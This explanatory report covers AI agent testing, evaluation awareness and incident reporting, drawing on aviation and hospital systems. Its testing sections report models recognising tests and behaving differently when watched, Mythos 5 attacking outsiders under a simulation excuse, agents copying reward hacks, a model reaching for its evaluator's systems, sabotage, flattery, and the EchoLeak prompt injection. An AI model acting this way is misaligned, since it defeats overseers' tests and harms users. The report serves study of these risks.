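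Anthropic said in November that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

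The 96 and 43 percent figures cannot be compared because they come from different tests and measure different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the more important criticism that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43 percent figure does not show whether the model became more or less careful, or by how much.

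There is some evidence that a model can behave better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task set up to tempt the model into cheating. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added one line to the instructions stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to dismiss, although peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports this comparison for only one task.

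An earlier model, Mythos 5, shows that a model can behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created an AISI test in which the model had tried to attack real outsiders. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its remarks about simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse and not only a mistake.

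Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models were aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either cause would produce the same clean test result, so the result alone can't show which one was responsible.

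Testers sometimes decline to draw a conclusion. *igor ivanov's shortform* quotes the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model talked so much about being evaluated that Apollo thought the tests provided little evidence.

If an agent can recognise tests, the rule of three can give an upper bound that is far too low. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Then only 1,000 of the retailer's 10,000 clean runs are evidence about live use, and the upper bound rises from 300 failures a day to 3,000. If the agent recognises every test, the clean runs put no upper bound on the live failure rate.

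Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, matters mainly for behavior the model can choose to change, such as cheating or ignoring a limit. An agent that mixes up two customers with the same name will probably do so in a test as well, unless it suspects a test and checks more carefully. Evaluation awareness is therefore a smaller worry for the retailer than unrepresentative test emails, but a much larger worry for a developer trying to show that a model would not deceive its overseers.

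Testers can make their tests more realistic, or look inside the model as Anthropic did. Reading the model's written reasoning takes less work but may become less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that when researchers in the AISI study told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The result does not show how often models leave things out unprompted.

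### Agents tested alone and used together

The rule of three also assumes that runs do not affect each other, which is false if agents can read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this question with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, counting each working session as an agent. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design, sample size and analysis before running each one.

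The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

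When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work.

Even in the opening round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid found the cause in a single sentence that only teams had been given. It told agents that their work would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Lone agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence is accurate and sounds harmless, so an engineer could easily add it to an agent's instructions without thinking the change needed new tests.

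Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked well when the cheat had no label, with 20 percent of agents cheating after it. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning.

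Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where the honest agents posted warnings, cheating was at 12 percent after the same three rounds.

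The results have limits. Most of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Every task was a programming problem that no honest solution could pass, so a teammate's cheat showed other agents a method that worked and suggested that cheating was tolerated. Agents may copy less where honest work can succeed. The cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

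The main comparison still holds. The same model, with the same rule in its instructions, rarely cheated when it worked alone but nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat succeed. A developer who had tested only single agents would have reported a cheating rate of 7 percent.

The refund agents would face a similar situation if they shared a log of past cases marked "resolved". If one agent closed a difficult complaint by paying without checking the order, the log would record a success. Other agents might then do the same with their difficult complaints, and the retailer could go from ten wrong payments a day to thousands within hours. Vaid recommends that evaluators show agents other agents' graded work, which the retailer could do by including a realistic log in its tests.

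### Finding faults, comparing versions and checking limits

Testing is much better at showing that a fault exists than at showing that there is none. It is also far more efficient when testers know where to look. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 comes from a customer who shares a name and postcode with somebody else, and the agent gets one in 100 of those requests wrong. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so testers who sample requests at random need about 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Testers who write only requests of this kind need about 300, but somebody still has to imagine the hazard of shared names first.

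Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model wrote about simulation. Testers can also find faults they were not looking for. UK AISI describes a test of hacking skills that its staff had misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the institute's own test systems by running code on an outside internet service. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

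Comparing two versions of a model is easier than measuring how often one fails, because many flaws in a test affect both versions alike. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. It cautioned that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have recognised them.

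A comparison can mislead if one version recognises tests more readily than the other. In peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less than Fable 5.1 under the ordinary instructions, and 46 points less when both were told about the benchmark. Telling them would account for half of the apparent improvement in the second test. Comparisons also work poorly for rare faults. The retailer would need roughly 2.3 million runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that an update had doubled the wrong-payment rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000.

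Limits enforced by ordinary software need far fewer tests. If a payment service enforces a £50 limit, an engineer who has read its code can test a handful of payments and know how it will handle millions of others. The same few tests would prove almost nothing about an agent that had only been told not to pay more than £50.

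## How does learning from incidents work, and when does it fail?

Suppose the retailer releases its agent without finding the fault that sends about ten refunds a day to the wrong account. Each wrong payment gives people a chance to find and remove the fault, but only if they complete six steps.

| Step | What it needs | How it might fail at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody who can tell a wrong result from a right one | The customer thinks her refund is slow, and the stranger keeps the money |
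| Preserving evidence | Records made at the time and kept long enough | The supplier deletes the agent's logs before the customer complains |
| Reporting | A known place to report to, and no penalty for using it | A clerk repays the customer and closes the complaint |
| Investigation | Evidence, skill, and independence from whoever may be at fault | The retailer cannot find out how the supplier trained the model |
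| Correction | A change that removes the cause, and the authority to make it | A new instruction fixes this customer's case but not similar ones |
| Sharing | Enough detail for others to recognise the same fault | The retailer tells other firms only that it had "a payment error" |

A failure at one step can waste the work done at the others. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots what had happened, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

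### Reporting and investigation in aviation

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for it, but NASA has run it since April 1976. NASA does not regulate airlines or punish pilots, so people have less to fear from telling it about their mistakes. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report whatever seems unsafe, including near misses.

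According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and group reports about the same event. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, removes everything else that could identify anyone, and destroys the original. But it passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database.

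Reporters also get limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use a report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence as long as four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
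- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The returned strip is the proof. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it quickly.

The system began with about 400 reports a month. It received 106,087 in 2023, and NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from these reports, about one for every 280. It cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but people often act anyway. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing taxiway markings by promising to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

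The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it depends on how many people fly and how willing they are to report. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. But a crew can usually recognise a bird strike and has little reason to hide it, so the figure for pilots' own mistakes may be much lower.

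A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, and its investigators discovered the near miss that preceded the TWA crash. Wei and Heim explain that the board has no regulatory power and is insulated from politics. It lets outside experts and interested companies take part in its investigations, and many cooperate because this gives them access to the evidence. The drawback is that the board has to rely on others to correct the causes it finds.

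### Harm that hospitals do not record

Hospitals have a harder time detecting harm, because their patients are already ill. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, reviewers at the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) first identified cases of harm among 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They then asked the hospitals whether their own reporting and monitoring systems had recorded those cases.

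Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives detailed figures for 266 harm events. The hospitals had missed 49 percent, and the reviewers could not tell whether another 16 percent had been recorded. The hospitals had definitely recorded the remaining 94. The reviewers had enough information to follow up 48 of these, and found that the hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. If those 48 were typical, only about 8 to 12 percent of all the harm events led to any improvement. The sample is small, but most of the events that led to no improvement were clearly never investigated.

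Staff left most of the missing events unrecorded for reasons other than fear of punishment. They did not regard 46 percent of these events as harm, often because the events were known complications of a treatment. Another 20 percent were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. Recording was not standard practice for roughly one in six, and several hospitals required staff to disclose only harm that led to serious injury or death. Hospitals were also no better at recording severe harm than temporary harm.

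Hospitals found most of the events they did record by reviewing medical records and monitoring patients in real time. This suggests that an organization finds more failures by looking for them than by waiting for reports. The retailer could check a random sample of refunds every day, although a sample of a few hundred would rarely include a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

Hospitals failed to report most events even when the law required it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers the same 94 recorded events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The requirement may have raised the reporting rate from 9 to 33 percent, but the numbers are small, and the events that hospitals had to report may have been more serious.

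In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* reported a lower rate, with hospitals capturing 14 percent of harm events. Some of the improvement since then may come from a change in definition, because the newer review also counted other kinds of monitoring.

A clerk at the retailer could easily make the same judgement as the hospital staff. If customers often complain about refunds, a complaint about a wrong payment looks ordinary, and the clerk will correct the payment without thinking of it as an incident.

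### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both strategies failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Its new MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

Boeing's requirements had missed the danger of a single faulty sensor, but people at the company had discussed what MCAS could do. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the staff of its Democratic majority, quotes a June 2016 internal email. The writer did not think MCAS was a safety problem, except that a pilot could fight it and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. According to the committee's staff, others at Boeing also raised concerns, and the company dismissed them. The FAA had also agreed, at Boeing's request,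 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Certification therefore failed partly because nobody followed up on a hazard that engineers had thought of.

A near miss on 28 October 2018 offered a chance to learn. A mechanic in Indonesia had just fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut the power to the moving part of the tail. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had used the switches.

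A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day, with the same sensor and without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November, only nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to treat such an event as a "runaway stabilizer", an older problem for which they already had a procedure. The FAA had deleted the draft order's reference to MCAS. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the symptoms of an MCAS failure were significantly different from those of a runaway stabilizer, so the order left pilots slower to diagnose the problem. Endsley's objection seems stronger, because pilots can only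 use a procedure if they realise it applies.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. Pilots could therefore have known about MCAS for four months before the second crash, but the software had not changed.

#### The FAA's estimate between the crashes

On 3 December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct it. The estimate assumed that 4,800 aircraft would eventually fly and that 1 percent of crews would fail to follow the November order, FlightGlobal reported. It also assumed that the other 99 percent would react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If every crew that failed to follow the order crashed, 15 crashes at a 1 percent failure rate would mean about 1,500 crews facing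 the fault.

The figure of 15 crashes covers decades of flying by a fleet that Boeing had mostly not yet built, so it is less damning than it sounds. Dickson said the FAA had used the analysis to decide how soon to require a correction. If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one every two years on average, and fewer at the start. An official who expected new software within months could have concluded that the risk in the meantime was small.

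The assumption about pilots is harder to defend. By December two crews had faced the fault. One crashed, and the other recovered with the help of a third pilot who happened to be there. Neither crew had seen the November order, so their experience does not disprove the 1 percent figure, but it hardly supports it. The result also depends heavily on that figure. If 10 percent of crews failed, the same calculation would give 150 crashes.

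On 10 March 2019, another sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. MCAS activated four times and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Under the FAA's assumption, the crew had only a 1 percent chance of crashing after such a failure. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the crash.

Aerospace America reported that Dickson defended the decision not to do so in December on the grounds that the agency had believed the emergency order was enough. Boeing added that its own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's. That agreement would be weak support if Boeing had made the same assumption about pilots.

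Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first crash in October 2019, seven months after the second. But the FAA had issued its order without that report, and it could have grounded the aircraft on the same evidence. Instead, it relied on a temporary measure that had not been shown to work and kept the aircraft flying while Boeing prepared a permanent fix.

The investigators also had trouble with evidence. A Lion Air mechanic gave them photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair but showed a different aircraft. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff had opened the crashed aircraft's maintenance records the day after the accident, when the airline should have sealed them. Nobody has established whether the staff changed the records.

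### Investigating one wrong payment

Investigators of AI agent incidents depend even more on records, because there is often no physical evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from accident investigation and sorts the possible causes into three groups.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the model's training data, the feedback and learning methods its developer used, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one case, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious email. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice information, understand it, choose an action or carry it out. The term only classifies behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

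Suppose two customers called Maria Silva live in the same block of flats and share a postcode. One returns a coat and asks for a refund without giving an order number, and the agent refunds the other customer. The missing order number is a contextual factor, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, and investigators could find several other factors in the log.

If the order search returned only the wrong Maria Silva, the search tool is at fault. If it returned both and the scaffolding passed only the first to the model, engineers should look at the scaffolding. If the model received both records but its written reasoning mentions only one, it probably failed to notice the other. If it noticed both but assumed they were the same person, it misunderstood the records. If it recognised that they might be different people but paid anyway, the investigator should check whether its standing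 instructions were to settle requests without bothering customers. A clerk who sees only the wrong payment cannot tell which of these happened, and fixing one may not prevent another.

To distinguish between the causes, Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that use their agents to keep three kinds of data:

- **Activity logs:** the standing instructions, the user's request, any outside information the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffolding, with times and identifiers.
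- **System information:** the exact model version and settings, technical documentation, and a record of changes to the model and the scaffolding. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the same version so that they can re-create the incident.
- **Tool information:** each tool's version and permissions, what the agent asked it to do, what it returned, any errors, and its state before and after. For the refund agent, this would include the balance of each order.

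Much of the log data contains personal information or trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the first report and keeping complete ones for investigators. Companies may not keep the logs long enough. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If a customer waits six weeks before asking about her refund, the supplier's records could already be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when an agent handles money or has access to users' accounts.

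Even complete logs might not show why a model made a decision. Its written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached the decision, so an investigator should treat that reasoning as a hypothesis to test, for instance by rerunning the same request with one record removed.

Outsiders usually have much less information. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an incoming message could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway, nor whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. Other companies with similar assistants learned that the attack was possible, but little about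 why it had worked.

### Correcting a model is not like replacing a part

A fault in a language model is harder to fix in isolation than a fault in an aircraft. When a mechanic replaces a faulty sensor, the new one has a specification, a workshop can test it, and the rest of the aircraft stays as it was. A language model has no separate part for matching customers to accounts. Its developer can train it to stop confusing people with the same name, but this adjusts numbers the model also uses for other tasks, so it may unintentionally change other behaviour.

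In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they might have caused the flattery. The company had full access to the model and its training records, yet it could offer only a hypothesis about the cause.

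A correction may also be too narrow. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training misbehaviour out of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Other training carried over to different situations. For example, teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

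This is a problem for learning from incidents, because the obvious response to an incident is to train the model on examples of it. If the developer then tested the model on similar examples, its results would improve even if the wider fault remained. The experiments were about misconduct, so they may not predict how well training would correct an innocent mistake, such as confusing two customers. They are still a good reason to test a correction on cases that look quite different from the original incident.

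Testing a correction properly takes work even when engineers know what triggers the fault. The refund agent gets about one in 100 requests wrong when two customers share a name and postcode. By the rule of three, engineers would need to test about 3,000 such requests without an error to show that a correction had brought the rate below one in 1,000. They would also need to test ordinary requests, in case the correction made the agent worse at something else.

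The retailer probably cannot retrain the model anyway. It can add an instruction telling the agent to ask for an order number, but the agent may not always follow it. It would be more reliable to make customers sign in before asking for a refund, and have the payment service send the money to whoever signed in. This is much closer to replacing a part, because engineers can inspect the new code and the model doesn't change. It would not help customers who have lost their passwords, and the model's maker would still be selling a model with the same fault to other companies.

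### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

For those other companies to benefit, the retailer has to tell somebody about the fault. Wei and Heim identify seven choices that anyone designing a system for such reports has to make. Applied to ASRS, they look like this:

| Choice | Main options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding somebody accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Mostly people who work in aviation, to NASA |
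| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger has developed | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Duty to report | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter |

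Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people hold back information that could lead to a fine. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Industries therefore tend to require reports of serious harm and run separate voluntary systems for near misses, which by one estimate are up to 300 times as common as harm.

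Mandatory reporting systems need precise definitions. Some American states excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

Learning from incidents also depends on who notices the harm and whom they tell. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres may each see part of the harm from a pesticide, so American authorities collect reports from all of them. In a European Commission poll, 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a public authority. If customers report AI agents' mistakes in the same way, the retailer will hear about most of the wrong payments they notice,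 while the model's maker and the government will hear about far fewer.

Having too many reporting channels also makes it hard to put the information together. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Pesticide reporting handles this better because local systems pass information up to state and national ones.

Many people have proposed an ASRS for AI, but copying the design may not be enough. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways on the same model, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and their employees have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.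 Agents also fail in many different industries, so there may be no single community whose members would recognise each other's near misses.

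## Can learning keep up with the speed at which agents are deployed?

The agent keeps making wrong payments while the retailer investigates the first complaint. The number of wrong payments depends on how often the agent runs. Use of AI agents is growing quickly, and developers replace the underlying models every few months.

### The growth in agents

There is no public count of all agent runs, so researchers use indirect signs, such as the number of tools that programmers publish for agents. The dominant standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, in about a year the number of public MCP tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million.

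*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the full paper on the same data, found that tools for changing something, such as editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The other tools only read or analyse information. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether agents called the tools. About 90 percent of downloads were for software development and other IT work, so an agent that pays refunds is still unusual. But AISI also counted MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer one or more tools, and found that the number able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

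User numbers have grown just as fast. OpenAI's Codex, an agent originally built for programming, had 1.6 million users in March 2026 (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026) and more than 5 million a week by early June (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and began counting the two products together. They had 10 million users on 21 July (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*, 2026) and more than 35 million by 29 September (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). All of these are OpenAI's own numbers, and the second product explains part of the rise since June. But the combined count alone grew 3.5-fold in ten weeks, doubling about every 39 days.

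Each user is also giving agents more to do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave agents at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

Meanwhile, OpenAI released three families of models in about five months: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 at the start of September. GPT-6.1 Sol followed later that month, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 days earlier, as 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) notes. Businesses are also moving quickly to the strongest models. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's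 frontier models and 1.4-fold for all its models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Those requests include ordinary chat, but their growth suggests that a fault in a new model will reach many users soon after release.

### How many failures happen before a correction?

A simple formula can illustrate how exposure affects the harm. Suppose a fault occurs with probability p in each run, and the agent runs N times a day. Somebody who can act on the fault notices each occurrence with probability q, independently of the others. After the first notice, correcting the fault takes T days. The expected number of occurrences before the correction is then:

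1/q + pNT

The 1/q is the expected number of occurrences up to and including the first one that somebody notices. Call this number E. At least one occurrence has to happen. With probability q somebody notices it, and the wait is over. With probability 1 − q nobody does, and the expected number still to come is E again, because past misses make the next notice no more or less likely. Therefore:

E = 1 + (1 − q)E

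Subtracting (1 − q)E from both sides gives qE = 1, so E = 1/q.

If an agent runs N times a day and a failure takes T days to correct, the agent runs NT times during the correction. A fraction p of those runs go wrong, so the failure occurs pNT times.

For the refund agent, p is 1 in 100,000 and N is one million, which gives ten wrong payments a day. Suppose the retailer notices 2 percent of them and needs 30 days to correct the fault. The 2 percent is invented, though many agent failures do go unnoticed. On average, the agent makes 50 wrong payments over about 5 days by the time the retailer notices one, and another 300 during the correction. If each refund is limited to £50, these 350 payments cost at most £17,500.

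The size of the business changes these results a great deal:

| Runs a day | Average wait for the first notice | Wrong payments up to then | Wrong payments during correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 days | 50 | 3 | 53 |
| 100,000 | 50 days | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 1 million | 5 days | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| 10 million | 12 hours | 50 | 3,000 | 3,050 |

The number of wrong payments before the first notice does not depend on the size of the deployment, though a large retailer reaches 50 sooner. The number made while the fault is being corrected grows in proportion to the deployment, so large businesses should focus on correcting faults faster and small ones on noticing more wrong payments. The retailer with a million runs a day would avoid 250 wrong payments by correcting faults in 5 days instead of 30, but only 25 by doubling the share it notices. A shop with 10,000 runs a day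 would also avoid 25 by doubling that share, but at most three by correcting faults faster.

The real numbers would probably be worse. One complaint is rarely enough to reveal a fault, because a clerk may take it for an isolated slip. If the retailer investigates only after the fifth complaint, the expected number of wrong payments up to that point is 5/q, or 250, and the 300 made during the correction bring the total to 550. The number of runs may also grow during the correction. If it doubled every 39 days, as the number of users of OpenAI's agents did in the summer, there would be about 400 wrong payments during the 30 days instead of 300.

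A correction is also less useful if the developer soon replaces the model. Suppose the retailer moves to a new model every 60 days. At a million runs a day, it needs about 35 days to notice and correct the fault, which leaves about 25 days to use the corrected agent. At 100,000 runs a day, noticing and correcting the fault takes about 80 days, so the model will usually have been replaced before the correction is ready. The new model may not have the old fault, but it may have others that nobody has noticed yet.

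Some corrections still work after the model is replaced. Requiring customers to sign in before they ask for a refund works with any model, but an instruction worded for the old model may not work with the new one.

### Speed can help

Fast deployment reveals rare faults sooner, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. A small shop would take well over a year to notice the fault in the refund agent, and by then it would have changed models several times. A large retailer would notice the same fault within a week, after the same number of wrong payments. If models last only a few months, rare faults will be found before the model is replaced only where there are many runs.

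Small businesses could get the same benefit by pooling their reports of faults. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a failure in one popular model affects every agent built on it. Suppose 100 shops use the same model, each with 10,000 runs a day. If each shop had to find and fix the fault alone, they would make about 5,300 wrong payments between them. If they all reported to the model's maker, and the maker corrected the model within 30 days of the first report, the total would be 350. This depends on shops sending in reports that do little for them individually, and on the maker recognising the fault from a single report.

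A developer can correct a model for everyone at once if the model runs on the developer's computers and customers use it over the internet. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* describes several such changes that OpenAI made after launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July. By 12 July, OpenAI had cut the amount of text that the model could consider at once from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, or word fragments, because the larger limit had caused unexpected billing problems. It had also rolled back an experiment with how much reasoning the model did. These changes took three days, which is too short a time for an airline or car manufacturer to alter every product in use.

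These changes adjusted the service around the model, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI could correct a fault in the model's behaviour as quickly. They also show the risk of central control. An agent that needed 300,000 tokens of instructions and records would have worked on launch day and exceeded the limit three days later, although its owner had changed nothing.

### Copies that nobody can recall

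A developer cannot correct an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, in the same way. The developer can publish a better version, but people who have copied the old one can keep running it for as long as they like. Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers have trouble even observing incidents with such models, and recommend collecting reports from every company in the chain between the developer and the user.

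T has no limit for copies that nobody updates. Suppose the refund agents ran on a downloadable model, and the businesses responsible for 5 percent of the million daily runs never installed the correction. Together, their agents would keep making one wrong payment every two days, or about 180 a year, after everyone else considered the problem fixed.

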